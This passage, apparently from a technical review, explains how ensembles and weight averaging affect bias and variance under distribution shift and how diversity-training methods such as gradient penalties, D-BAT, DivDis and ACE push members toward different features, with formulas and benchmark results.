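The small-bias assumption also requires more than high ID accuracy. In Waterbirds, a rule that uses only the background is right on 95% of ID photographs but wrong on the other 5%, and the assumption must hold on these exceptions too. Ramé and colleagues also derive a version without this assumption. It includes the ID bias on shared inputs, weighted by how often each input occurs in the test data. The background rule has a squared bias of 1 on each exception, so its squared bias averages 0.05 on ID data. Although the labels have not changed, the average rises to 0.5 on the test data because half of the photographs there are exceptions.

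The general version also has an interaction term that can be negative. If the training procedure misestimates the training rule in the same direction as the rule later changes, the two errors partly cancel. Builders can't count on this unless they know how the rule will change.

A change in the relation between a shortcut and the label can increase the bias by changing labels, making exceptions more frequent or introducing entirely new inputs. Covariate shift can increase it too. Suppose half of the blue-sky members call a gull at dusk a bird and the other half don't. Their average output is 0.5, so the squared bias and the variance are both 0.25. For a bird on a lawn, where they all output 0, the squared bias is 1 and the variance is 0. Averaging many independent members would remove the variance for the dusk photograph but leave the bias for both photographs.

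In 2022, Ramé and colleagues tested averaging under a strong correlation shift on ColoredMNIST, a dataset of coloured handwritten digits. Colour predicts the label in the training data, and the relation is reversed in the hardest test. Averaging standard models barely changed accuracy on the reversed data. A single model was right on 10.3% of it, an ensemble of 20 on 9.9%, and a weight average of 20 on 10.6%. Picking the single model by its accuracy on the test distribution raised its accuracy to 21.5%, while the ensemble stayed at 9.9%. Invariant risk minimization, a training method that aims to make a model rely on features whose relation to the label stays the same across several training datasets, reached 58.5% with the same kind of selection.

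### What increases the variance

Proposition 3 links variance to the distance between training and test inputs. The two datasets and the network's initial parameters are fixed, so the variance comes from all other randomness in training. The proposition assumes that the network is in the kernel regime, an idealisation for very wide networks in which the network behaves like a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model that predicts from the similarity between inputs. A fixed function $\kappa(x,x')$, called the kernel, gives the similarity of two inputs and depends only on the initial parameters.

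A further assumption simplifies the formula. Every training input has the same similarity to itself, $\lambda_S$, and almost none to any other training input. The variance at a test input $x$ is then approximately

$$\text{var}(x) \approx \kappa(x,x) - \frac{1}{\lambda_S}\sum_{i=1}^{n_S} \kappa(x,x_i)^2$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_{n_S}$ are the training inputs. For example, let every input have a similarity of 1 to itself. A test photograph with a similarity of 0.9 to one training photograph and 0 to the rest has a variance of $1-0.81=0.19$. If the highest similarity is only 0.3, the variance is 0.91. Training data constrain the prediction less when the test photograph resembles them less.

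Averaging over the test inputs gives the proposition:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{var}(x)] = \frac{n_S}{2\lambda_S}\,\text{MMD}^2 + \lambda_T - \frac{n_S}{2\lambda_S}\,\beta_T + O(\epsilon)$$

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the distance between two sets of inputs, here calculated with the squared kernel. $\lambda_T$ is the average similarity of each test input to itself, $\beta_T$ is the average squared similarity between different test inputs, and $\epsilon$ bounds the similarity between different training inputs. $\lambda_T$ and $\beta_T$ are fixed for a given test set, so the variance rises as the training inputs become less like the test inputs.

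The variance formula doesn't include the labels, so a shift that changes only the labels can increase the bias but doesn't change the variance. New inputs can increase both.

The assumptions are strong for real networks. Photographs of the same kind of bird usually resemble one another, and earlier measurements found that trained networks' kernels group related examples. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge this and sketch an extension to grouped examples, but leave a full proof to later work. The kernel regime also rules out changes in the network's features during training, and many networks come to rely on shortcuts through such changes.

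Even if the variance rises as the proposition predicts, averaging may not remove it. Ramé and colleagues point out that averaging divides the variance term by $M$, but the covariance term remains, and their proposition gives no value for it. If the variance rises from 0.02 to 0.10 and the covariance rises with it from 0.006 to 0.09, an ensemble of ten reduces the error by only 0.009. Averaging can remove the variance added by covariate shift only to the extent that the members respond differently to the new inputs.

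### Can averaging reduce bias?

The four-term formula gives the ensemble the same bias as a single member because it assumes the members are identically distributed. If they come from different procedures, their biases can cancel, an effect Wood and colleagues call disparity. For a flock of 10 birds, one procedure might always count 7 and another always 13. Each has a squared bias of 9, but their average is 10, the correct count.

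The same pair also satisfies the assumption of identical distribution if the builder shuffles the two models before numbering them. "Member 1" is then equally likely to count 7 or 13, and so is "member 2". Each member has an average prediction of 10, a bias of 0 and a variance of 9. Their covariance is −9, because one is always too low when the other is too high. The formula gives $0 + \frac{9}{2} - \frac{9}{2} = 0$, the same error as before. Ramé and colleagues use a similar shuffle to apply their formula to snapshots from a single training run, which are not identically distributed in their original order.

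Whether averaging "reduces bias" thus depends partly on how we decompose the error. We can describe the same cancellation as the members' biases offsetting each other or as a negative covariance offsetting the variance. In practice, the benefit depends on whether the members err in different directions on the shifted data.

Proposition 2 limits where that can happen. If a photograph occurs in both distributions and its label changes, all members that fit the training data make the same mistake, so their errors cannot cancel. On new inputs, members can differ even if they all fit the training data. Deliberately biased members can help there, as long as their errors are not all in the same direction.

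### Members that use different shortcuts

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, develop this idea into a theory of why ensembles work on OOD data. They argue that members can rely on shortcuts, as long as they use different ones.

Their example is a classifier for camels, cows and dogs. In training, each animal has its own typical background and its own typical fur. One member uses the animal's shape and the background, and the other uses shape and fur. The test photograph shows a dog with brown, camel-like fur standing on grass, where the training cows stood. The members' scores are:

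| | Dog | Cow | Camel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Both members are wrong, but averaging their predictions produces the right answer because shape gives both of them some evidence for "dog", while their shortcuts favour different wrong answers.

Averaging can turn wrong members into a right ensemble only if there are at least three classes. With only "bird" and "no bird", two wrong members both score the same wrong answer higher, so their average does too. The ensemble can still gain, but only where at least one member is right.

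Lin and colleagues found many such corrections in real models. They averaged the weights of CLIP, a pre-trained image model, and a copy of it fine-tuned on ImageNet photographs. Across five shifted versions of ImageNet, average accuracy was 58.1% for the original model, 53.8% for the fine-tuned model, and 63.0% for the weight average. On OOD data, the weight average correctly classified many images that both models had got wrong. Images that both models got right and the average got wrong made up only about 0.5% of each dataset. Some of the corrections could be accidents of averaging parameters in a nonlinear network, so the researchers used the share of these newly wrong images as a rough estimate of such accidents and subtracted it from the share of corrections.

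Their mathematical model has three classes and two kinds of features. Reliable features always indicate the correct class. Shortcuts do so in training, but after the shift each one has a probability $p$ of indicating one of the three classes at random instead. A member adds up the evidence from the features it has learned and picks the class with the highest total. Training data are unlimited, so none of the errors come from fitting noise.

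Suppose two members each use two reliable features and three shortcuts, with none in common. A member is wrong if all three of its shortcuts indicate the same wrong class, because they outweigh the two reliable features. The average combines four reliable features with six shortcuts, so nearly all six have to fail in the same direction. Lin and colleagues give an error rate of $p^3/9$ for each member and $2p^5/81 + 17p^6/729$ for the ensemble. At $p=0.9$ these are 8.1% and 2.7%. (Counting the cases directly, with ties split evenly, reproduces the ensemble's rate but gives $5p^3/27$, or 13.5%, for each member. The benefit may therefore be larger than the paper states.)

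The model also shows how much overlap between the members costs. Take two members that each learn $n_v$ reliable features and $n_s$ shortcuts, and let $o$ be the fraction of shortcuts they share. The OOD accuracies are

$$\text{member: } F_p(t), \qquad \text{ensemble: } F_p\!\left(t\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+o}}\right), \qquad t = \frac{(1-p)\,n_s+n_v}{\sqrt{n_s}}$$

where $F_p$ is an increasing function. The ensemble's advantage comes from the square root, which is 1.41 if the members share no shortcuts, 1.15 if they share half, and 1 if they share all of them. In the last case, averaging has no effect. Overlap plays the same role here as correlation does for variance, since the average of two members with correlation $o$ has $(1+o)/2$ times the variance of one. Sharing reliable features does not reduce the benefit.

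In this model, averaging weights makes a feature that both members use count four times as much as an unshared one, while averaging predictions makes it count only twice as much. The extra weight helps if the members share reliable features but use different shortcuts, and can hurt if they share shortcuts. Lin and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why weight averages sometimes outperform ensembles on OOD data.

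To test the theory, they built MultiColorMNIST, a dataset that adds 32 coloured patches to each image of a handwritten digit. Each patch's colour matches the label perfectly in training and becomes random with probability $p$ at test time. A second version has 32 identical patches, so it contains only one shortcut. On each version, they trained pairs of small networks that differed only in their initial parameters.

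| Test data | First member | Second member | Ensemble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One shortcut, $p=0.4$ | 64.1% | 64.2% | 64.1% |
| 32 shortcuts, $p=0.4$ | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| 32 shortcuts, $p=0.7$ | 71.1% | 71.8% | 78.6% |
| 32 shortcuts, $p=0.9$ | 26.0% | 26.6% | 29.3% |

With one shortcut, averaging did not improve accuracy. The ensemble got 64%, the same as a rule based on colour alone, because the colour is random for 40% of images and a random colour is wrong nine times out of ten. With 32 shortcuts, different initial parameters led the networks to use different patches, and averaging helped at every level of shift shown. But at $p=0.9$, the ensemble was still wrong on most images, even though the digits' shapes remained perfectly informative, because averaging weakened the effect of the shortcuts without making the networks use the shapes.

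Lin and colleagues argue that the theory of Ramé and colleagues, unlike their own, explains only the variance. The disagreement is smaller than it looks because the two groups define variance differently. For Lin and colleagues, variance comes from fitting noise in a limited sample, so the use of shortcuts counts as bias. For Ramé and colleagues, variance includes all differences between runs. The pairs of networks in the experiment differ only by chance, so differences in which patches they use count as variance under Ramé and colleagues' definition. Both theories imply that averaging fails when every member relies on the same shortcut, as in the first row of the table.

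The argument also depends on shortcuts failing independently. The 32 patches do so by design, but natural shortcuts may not. When a bird moves from the sky to a lawn, the background's colour, texture and brightness change together, so three members that each use a different one of these features would still make the same mistake. The theory gives the average accuracy over random shifts, but if a particular shift makes all the shortcuts indicate the same wrong class, the ensemble can fail as badly as its members.

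Adding a weak model can also make the average worse. In one of the paper's examples, with $p=0.9$, the first member has 5 reliable features and 20 shortcuts, which gives $t=1.57$. Adding a second member with 20 different shortcuts and no reliable features lowers the corresponding value for the ensemble to 1.42. If the second member has one reliable feature of its own, the value is 1.58, and the pair is slightly better than the first member alone.

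Differences in confidence cause a similar problem, because the more confident member dominates the average. On one shifted version of ImageNet, the fine-tuned model was right on 37% of the images but had an average confidence above 70%. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned it again with two standard techniques that reduce overconfidence, and the weight average's OOD accuracy rose from 63.0% to 64.9%. Rescaling the original fine-tuned model's parameters improved accuracy almost as much, which suggests that most of the gain came from better-matched confidence.

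### Why harsher covariate shifts can require larger ensembles

These results don't establish how many members an ensemble needs. *Ensembles of Random Partition-Based Models under Covariate Shift* (Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly, 2026) answers this for a simpler type of model, related to random forests. Each member divides the input space into random cells without using the training data. To make a prediction, the ensemble finds the cell that contains the test input in each of the $M$ partitions and averages the labels of the training examples in those cells, counting each example once for every one of those cells it falls in.

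Such a model does badly where the cells contain little training data. Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly therefore measure the severity of a covariate shift by

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\nu\big(Z^1_X\cup\dots\cup Z^M_X\big)}\right]$$

where $X$ is a random test input, $Z^m_X$ is its cell in partition $m$, and $\nu$ gives the proportion of the training distribution that falls in a region. If the combined cells around a test input hold 1% of the training distribution, that input contributes 100 to the average. If they hold 0.1%, it contributes 1,000. Adding a partition can only enlarge the combined region, so the severity never rises with $M$. It falls only if the partitions differ, since identical ones would cover the same region.

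This measure controls the variance part of their error bound. Let $\lambda$ be the fineness of the partitions, with larger values giving smaller cells, and suppose that the severity grows no faster than $\lambda^\gamma$. For $n$ training examples, the expected squared error is then at most a constant times

$$\frac{1}{\lambda^{2\beta}} + \frac{\lambda^\gamma}{n}$$

The number $\beta$, between 0 and 1, describes how smoothly the correct output varies with the input. Smaller cells reduce the first term, because the examples in them are more similar to the test input, but increase the second, because fewer examples remain. The best compromise is $\lambda \approx n^{1/(2\beta+\gamma)}$, which gives an error of order

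$$n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+\gamma)}$$

Without a shift, the number of input dimensions replaces $\gamma$. A severe covariate shift therefore slows learning in the same way as adding input dimensions.

The result about ensemble size comes from an example with a single input between 0 and 1. Test inputs are spread evenly, while training inputs have the density $(\alpha+1)x^\alpha$, which makes them scarce near 0. With $\alpha=2$, a tenth of the test inputs lie below 0.1, but only a thousandth of the training inputs do. A larger $\alpha$ makes the shift more severe. Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly prove that, for an ensemble of $M$ members, the severity is infinite if $M\le\alpha$, and the ensemble learns at the best possible rate if $M\ge\alpha+2$. This guarantee requires four members when $\alpha=2$ and ten when $\alpha=8$.

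The reason is that random partitions sometimes produce a tiny cell, which contains almost no training data if it surrounds a test input near 0. With several partitions, the combined region is tiny only if all the cells are. The probability that all $M$ cells extend less than a small distance $t$ to the right is roughly proportional to $t^M$, while the average contribution to the severity in that case grows like $t^{-\alpha}$. With too few members, cases where all the cells are tiny are common enough to make the average infinite. A more severe shift makes each of these cases contribute more to the average, so the ensemble needs more members to make them rarer.

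For $\beta=1$, the best rate in this example is $n^{-2/(2+\alpha)}$. Halving the error takes about four times as much data when $\alpha=2$ and eight times as much when $\alpha=4$. A large enough ensemble attains this rate but cannot improve on it.

The infinite severity means that this method of proof gives no guarantee for a smaller ensemble, though a smaller ensemble may still work. A single model can reach the same rate if it averages all training labels within a fixed distance of the test input, because it has no randomly tiny cells. Random partitions can produce such cells, which is a bigger problem under covariate shift, and the ensemble compensates for them.

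The theorem also requires the training distribution to cover, at least thinly, every region where test inputs occur. It could apply to birds at dusk if a few training photographs had orange skies. If none did, the theorem would not apply, a case Ramé and colleagues call support mismatch. Extra members cannot supply the missing examples, and any benefit depends on how the members extrapolate.

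## Training models to rely on different features

Diversity training adds a term to the training loss that rewards differences between members, in the hope that at least one bird classifier will use the outline. But every member also has to fit the labelled photographs, and members that do so give the same answers on them, so the term has to measure differences in another way. It can compare how the members' outputs would change if the training photographs changed slightly, or compare their answers on extra unlabelled photographs.

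### Comparing members at the training photographs

In 2021, Teney and colleagues compared the members' input gradients. A model's input gradient gives the change in its output for a small change in each part of the input. For a member that relies on blue sky, the gradient is large for the colour of the background and close to zero for the shape of the bird. The similarity of two members $g_1$ and $g_2$ at an input $h$ is the dot product of their gradients:

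$$\delta_{1,2}(h) = \nabla_h g_1^\star(h)\cdot\nabla_h g_2^\star(h)$$

Here $g^\star$ is the score of the class that the member ranks highest. The dot product is large when the same small changes to the photograph would raise or lower both scores. The training loss adds up these similarities over all pairs of members and all training examples $h^k$:

$$\sum_i \mathcal{R}(g_i) + \lambda\sum_{i\neq j}\sum_k \delta_{i,j}(h^k)$$

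$\mathcal{R}$ is the ordinary classification loss, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The members start from different random parameters, because identical members would receive identical updates and stay identical. At each step they process the same batch of photographs, and a single update lowers both their classification losses and the similarities. To save computation, the members can share a pre-trained network that turns each photograph into a list of features. In that case, only a small classifier on top differs between members, and $h$ stands for the features instead of the pixels.

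A simplified bird task shows why different gradients lead to different predictions after a shift. Describe each photograph by two numbers, one for blue and one for a bird's outline. Both are 1 for every bird in the training set and 0 for every other photograph. A member that outputs the first number has the gradient $(1,0)$, and one that outputs the second has $(0,1)$. Their dot product is 0, whereas two blue-sky members have a dot product of 1. Near a training photograph $h^{\text{tr}}$, a member's output is approximately

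$$g(h) \approx g(h^{\text{tr}}) + (h-h^{\text{tr}})\cdot\nabla g(h^{\text{tr}})$$

The step from a bird against blue sky, $(1,1)$, to a bird on a lawn, $(0,1)$, is $(-1,0)$. It lowers the blue member's output from 1 to 0 and leaves the outline member's at 1. The labels fix the first term of the approximation for every member, but the penalty makes the second term differ, so the members' predictions differ more as photographs become less like the training data.

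The penalty's dot product also shrinks if all the gradients become smaller, so a collection could lower its loss without using any new features. Teney and colleagues recognised this and compared their method with penalties on the size of the gradients alone.

The members were first trained one after another, each with a penalty for resembling the earlier ones, but they differed only marginally. On images containing a handwritten digit, each new member used another pixel of the same digit and never a different part of the image. Training all members together worked much better.

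### Why a different solution is a more complex one

The gradient penalty does not favour outlines over sky, but Teney and colleagues expected it to help because of an argument about the order in which training finds solutions. If simplicity bias is strong, default training produces the simplest rule that fits the training photographs, so any member that departs from the default must use a more complex one.

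Penalizing similarity between models can help on shifted data if the shortcut is the simplest rule and the intended rule is more complex. Models learn the simplest rule by default, so any departure from it is then at least in the right direction, and even the average model may improve. If the intended rule is the simplest, the default is already right and the penalty can only lead models away from it. For example, the same training that helps a bird classifier would harm a classifier meant to detect blue backgrounds. Without knowing which rule is simpler, one would expect the penalty to make about as many models worse as better. Teney and colleagues accordingly say that the benefit depends on the task.

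The argument also gives a reason to expect more complex features, but not features that work better on out-of-distribution data. A rule that combines the texture of the sky with the brightness of the foreground is more complex than a rule about blue, but it is no better when the background is a lawn. The argument also assumes that default training relies on the simplest feature. When two features are about equally simple, default training may use some of both, and members can then differ from it by using more of either one.

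### Collages, activities and drawing styles

Teney and colleagues built collages of four small grey images to check whether the penalty uncovers features that training normally ignores. One block shows a handwritten 0 or 1 from the MNIST dataset, one a house-number digit from SVHN, one a pullover or coat from Fashion-MNIST, and one a car or truck from CIFAR-10. In the 51,200 training collages, each block alone is enough to predict the label. In each of the four test sets, only one block still predicts the label, and the other three are random. A member that uses only the handwritten digit therefore scores close to 100% on one test set and 50% on the others.

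The table gives the accuracy (in %) of the best member on each test set. The members are small networks with two hidden layers. The last row comes from networks trained on collages in which only the tested block was informative, so it shows the highest accuracy this architecture could achieve.

| | Handwritten digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
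| 32 members, different seeds | 99.7 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 50.1 | 62.7 |
| 32 members, gradient penalty | 95.6 | 81.8 | 69.2 | 61.1 | 76.9 |
| 96 members, gradient penalty | 95.8 | 84.7 | 71.7 | 61.7 | 78.5 |
| Upper bound | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 | 83.9 |

None of the 32 independently seeded networks learned anything useful about the other three blocks. Several standard regularisation methods hardly changed this, and the best, dropout, averaged 65.3%. With the gradient penalty, collections of the same size contained members for all four blocks in each of five repetitions. The 96-member collection closed about three quarters of the gap between the seeded networks and the upper bound, but the best member's error rate on the handwritten digit rose from 0.3% to 4.2%.

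The averages in the table don't describe any single model, because the members specialised. In a 32-member collection, the best model for house numbers was close to chance on the handwritten digit. Teney and colleagues found the best member for each block by scoring all of them on the test set. This oracle selection gives an upper limit on what selection without the test labels could achieve. The collage experiment therefore shows that the collection contains useful members, but it doesn't show how to find them without those labels.

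Natural photographs gave smaller gains. In the Biased Activity Recognition (BAR) dataset, models recognise six activities whose usual setting changes between training and test. For example, climbers are on rock in the training images and on ice in the test images. PACS contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object, and models train on three of these styles and are tested on the fourth. The following accuracies (in %) are for collections of 64 small classifiers on top of a shared pre-trained network, with the PACS results averaged over the four test styles.

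| | Average member | Ensemble | Best member (oracle) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BAR, different seeds | 62.0 | 63.1 | 64.9 |
| BAR, gradient penalty | 64.4 | 66.1 | 67.1 |
| PACS, different seeds | 82.0 | 82.0 | 82.9 |
| PACS, gradient penalty | 82.9 | 82.5 | 84.2 |

On both datasets the average member improved along with the best one, as the one-sided argument predicts for tasks where the shortcut is the simpler feature. But the loophole in the penalty matters on BAR, where the best member reached 67.0% with a plain penalty on the size of each member's gradients, and the same with a penalty on the size of the output scores. The gain in the best member therefore didn't require pressure to differ. Diversity may have helped the ensemble more, which reached 66.1%, compared with 64.5% and 65.2% for the two simpler penalties. All of these numbers are optimistic, because Teney and colleagues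 chose the strength of every penalty on BAR by accuracy on the OOD test set.

The PACS ensemble was slightly less accurate than its own average member, as can happen with 0/1 loss. The best evidence that oracle selection had picked out something real came from a transfer test. Teney and colleagues took the member that did best on art paintings and used it, without further training, to detect horses and people in another dataset, VLCS. Its score was 79.7, compared with 74.6 for the best independently seeded member and 74.1 for the best member trained with the gradient-size penalty. (The score is the percentage of cases in which a model ranks a random image with the object above a random image without it, so 50 is chance.)

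### Comparing answers on unlabelled photographs

Builders often have photographs from the new setting without labels for them. If some of these show birds on lawns and aircraft in blue skies, members can reveal that they rely on different features simply by giving different answers. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, turned this into a method called D-BAT, short for "diversity-by-disagreement training". It begins with one model trained in the usual way, which will probably rely on blue. The builder then freezes that model and trains a new one to fit the labelled photographs while disagreeing with the frozen one on the unlabelled photographs. With $p_1(x)$ and $p_2(x)$ as the two models' probabilities of "bird", the penalty for agreeing on photograph $x$ is

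$$\mathcal{A}(x) = -\ln\big[\,p_1(x)\,(1-p_2(x)) + (1-p_1(x))\,p_2(x)\,\big]$$

The expression in brackets is the probability that the two models would give different labels if each drew its label at random from its own probabilities. Suppose the frozen model gives a bird on a lawn a probability of 0.1. If the new model also gives 0.1, they differ with probability 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. If the new model gives 0.9, they differ with probability 0.82 and the penalty falls to 0.20. The new model's full loss is

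$$\frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{\text{labelled}} \mathcal{L}(h_2(x),y) + \alpha\sum_{\text{unlabelled}} \mathcal{A}(x)\Big)$$

where $h_2$ is the new model, $N$ is the number of examples and $\alpha$ is the weight on disagreement. For a larger collection, each further member has to disagree with all the earlier ones. With more than two classes, the method treats one model's predicted class as "bird" and all the other classes together as "no bird".

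Pagliardini and colleagues derive the method from a worst-case bound. They assume that at least one rule is optimal on both the training data and the shifted data. Then the frozen model's loss on the shifted data cannot exceed its greatest possible disagreement there with a rule that fits the training data:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OOD}}(h_1, h_{\text{true}}) \le \max_{h_2\ \text{fits training}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{OOD}}(h_1,h_2)$$

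D-BAT searches for the rule that reaches this maximum. If it finds only rules that agree with the frozen model, that model is safe on those photographs. If it finds one that disagrees, the builder has a second candidate.

In a simple case, the new model provably uses the other feature. Blue sky and a bird's outline always appear together in the labelled data, the frozen model uses blue, and every unlabelled photograph has exactly one of the two features. The labels force the new model to output 1 when both features are present and 0 when neither is. Disagreement forces it to output 1 for a bird on a lawn, where the frozen model outputs 0, and 0 for an aircraft in a blue sky, where the frozen model outputs 1. Only the outline rule meets all four conditions. The proof depends on these unlabelled photographs, because if every unlabelled bird also had blue sky behind it, disagreement would give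 the new model no information about outlines.

D-BAT trains its members one after another, an approach that failed when members were trained to have different gradients. Pagliardini and colleagues found that training both members at once was unstable and tended to produce two moderately complex models, losing the simplest one. Builders may still want the simplest model because they don't know which feature is the shortcut. D-BAT's use of sequential training is probably compatible with the earlier failure. A new member can have a different gradient from the frozen one by using a neighbouring patch of sky, but that patch will usually be blue when the rest of the sky is, so the two members will still agree about most unlabelled photographs.

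However, disagreement alone doesn't guarantee that members use different features. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, note that a model and its opposite disagree about everything while relying on the same feature. If a new bird classifier can tell the training photographs from the unlabelled ones, it could use blue normally on the training set and reverse its answers on the unlabelled set. Pagliardini and colleagues note that D-BAT fails this way when telling the two datasets apart is easier than learning another feature.

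Lee and colleagues therefore train members whose answers on the unlabelled photographs are statistically independent. Their method, DivDis, uses one network with several output heads, and each head acts as a member. For each pair of heads, the loss includes the mutual information of their predicted labels $a$ and $b$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MI}} = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\ln\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

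Suppose two heads each answer "bird" for half of the unlabelled photographs. The mutual information between their answers is 0.69 if they always agree or always disagree, because in both cases one answer determines the other. It is 0 if knowing one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's, in which case they agree on about half of the photographs.

A head that gives every unlabelled photograph the same label would also be independent of the others, so Lee and colleagues add an optional term to prevent this. It penalises each head if its proportion of "bird" predictions differs from an expected proportion, such as the one in the training data. The full loss is the classification loss of all heads, plus the mutual information of all pairs and this penalty, each with its own weight.

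After training, DivDis picks one head as the final model. It ranks the unlabelled photographs by how much the heads disagree about them, someone labels the top few, and the head that gets the most of these right is kept. Labelling random photographs also works but takes more labels, because the heads agree about many of them. With two heads, Lee and colleagues normally used 16 labels.

### Results with planted shortcuts

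In 2022, Pagliardini and colleagues tested both methods on three tasks they built so that a shortcut predicts the label perfectly during training. One is a version of ColoredMNIST in which each of the ten digits has its own colour during training. The other two place a handwritten 0 or 1 next to a picture of clothing (a coat or a dress) or a vehicle (a car or a truck), and the correct label at test time is the clothing or the vehicle. In the test images, the colour is random in the first task and the handwritten digit is random in the other two. The unlabelled images came from the same distribution as the test images.

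| Task | Chance | Ordinary training | D-BAT, better of two members |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digit shape, with colour as shortcut | 10% | 12.3% | 90.2% |
| Clothing, with handwritten digit as shortcut | 50% | 52.9% | 94.8% |
| Vehicle, with handwritten digit as shortcut | 50% | 50.0% | 73.3% |

D-BAT needed only two members for these results, whereas the gradient penalty worked best with dozens. But D-BAT also used more information. The unlabelled images showed shapes and colours in new combinations, and Pagliardini and colleagues chose the better member using labelled validation images in which the shortcut was random. The gains were smaller when the unlabelled images came from elsewhere. On the vehicle task, unlabelled pictures of frogs, cats and other things raised accuracy only to 58.0%.

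Results varied widely on data with natural or partial shortcuts. The selected model's accuracy rose from 86.0% to 88.7% on Waterbirds and from 80.3% to 93.1% on Camelyon17, a cancer-detection dataset in which the test images come from a new hospital. On Office-Home, where models must recognise everyday objects in a new visual style, it rose from 50.4% to 51.1%, which is within the noise. D-BAT ensembles did slightly worse than the selected model on Waterbirds (87.5%) and Camelyon17 (91.9%), but better on Office-Home (52.7%), where no single model was clearly better than the others.

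The best weight on disagreement, $\alpha$, ranged from 1 to one millionth, the value for Camelyon17. Pagliardini and colleagues explain that when the unlabelled data resemble the training data and the frozen model is already mostly right about them, a large $\alpha$ forces the new model to make errors. They also say that large networks can easily disagree in superficial ways.

Lee and colleagues first demonstrated DivDis on points in a plane. The training points lie in two opposite quadrants, so either coordinate predicts the label, while the unlabelled points lie in all four. Two heads first fit the training points in similar ways, then learned rules based on different features. On larger tasks with perfect shortcuts, DivDis with 4 labels from the shifted data outperformed two fine-tuning methods that used 128. On standard Waterbirds, where the shortcut is imperfect, DivDis improved worst-group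 accuracy by over 15% when the researchers tuned its settings without information about the backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it classifies worst, such as waterbirds on land.

### How often members should disagree

Both losses implicitly assume that the two rules disagree on a particular share of the unlabelled photographs. Most photographs collected in a new place may still show birds against blue sky or streets without birds, and the blue rule and the outline rule both classify these correctly. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, call the share on which the rules disagree the mix rate. They prove that D-BAT's disagreement term is at its lowest for the correct pair of rules only if the mix rate is 100%. For DivDis, the mix rate has to be exactly the one at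 which the two rules are independent, which is 50% if each rule answers "bird" half of the time. When the mix rate differs from the one a loss assumes, that loss can reward a member for giving up a correct answer.

Their own method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), rewards disagreement on only some of the photographs. The builder sets a lower bound on the mix rate, say 10%. For two members and 100 unlabelled photographs, training then repeats these steps:

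1. For every photograph, calculate the probability that member 1 answers "no bird" and member 2 answers "bird", and the probability of the reverse.
2. Take the five photographs with the highest probability of the former combination and the five with the highest probability of the latter.
3. Treat those answers as if they were labels, and train each member towards its own answer while it also fits the labelled data.

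For two members, the added loss is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x\in T_{01}}\big[\ell(0\mid x,\theta_1)+\ell(1\mid x,\theta_2)\big]+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x\in T_{10}}\big[\ell(1\mid x,\theta_1)+\ell(0\mid x,\theta_2)\big]$$

Here $T_{01}$ and $T_{10}$ are the two sets of chosen photographs, $k$ is the size of each set, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the members' parameters, and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy for the assigned answer. The method does not constrain the members' predictions on the other 90 photographs. In practice, it repeats the steps on each batch and raises the bound gradually from zero, so that early guesses affect only the photographs on which the members differ most.

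The next table applies each loss to the pair of members a builder wants, one using blue and one using outlines. Each member gives its answer a probability of 0.99 and answers "bird" half the time. The losses are on different scales, so each value should be compared with zero, the lowest possible, rather than with the other values. If a value isn't close to zero, training can lower the loss by moving away from the correct pair.

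| Mix rate of the unlabelled photographs | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D-BAT | 3.53 | 1.97 | 0.02 |
| DivDis | 0.33 | 0 | 0.60 |
| ACE, lower bound 10% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| ACE, lower bound 50% | 7.39 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

ACE has a low loss for the correct pair whenever the true mix rate is at least as high as the bound. If the bound is above the true rate, the method forces disagreement where both members are right, and the loss becomes large. A low loss isn't enough to identify the correct pair, though. Daniels and colleagues note that ordinary training gives the lowest possible loss to every pair that fits the training data, including the correct one.

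ACE also addresses D-BAT's dependence on its frozen model. If blue and outline are about equally simple, the frozen model may use both and give a bird on a lawn a probability of 0.5. The probability that the two models disagree is then $0.5(1-p_2)+0.5\,p_2 = 0.5$ whatever the new model predicts, so the penalty doesn't push the new model towards either feature. ACE trains both members together and amplifies any small differences between them. It also trains them towards definite answers, which discourages intermediate probabilities when the two features conflict.

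Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks with perfect shortcuts, including versions of Waterbirds, a dataset of celebrity faces and a language task. They varied the mix rate from 10% to 100% and measured how well the two members matched the two features. The results largely followed the theory. DivDis did best at a mix rate of 50% and D-BAT at 100%, and each did worse as the mix rate moved away from that value. ACE with a bound of 10% was the best method at a mix rate of 10%. With a bound of 50%, it was best at mix rates of 50% and above but did poorly at lower rates.

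They also ran the methods on the original Waterbirds dataset, where 5% of the examples are exceptions. In the table below, background accuracy is how accurately the better-matching member tells land from water. It shows whether training has separated the two features.

| Method | Bird accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Background accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 51.1% | 63.1% |
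| D-BAT | 60.2% | 33.1% | 68.7% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 67.7% | 72.9% |
| ACE, lower bound 10% | 88.9% | 53.9% | 74.0% |
| ACE, lower bound 50% | 92.8% | 70.9% | 90.7% |

ACE's lead over DivDis in recognising birds is within the variation between runs. The difference in background accuracy is much larger, so ACE separated the features better without clearly improving the bird model, which is the one a builder would use. As in the other experiments, Daniels and colleagues used test labels to decide which member to score on which feature.

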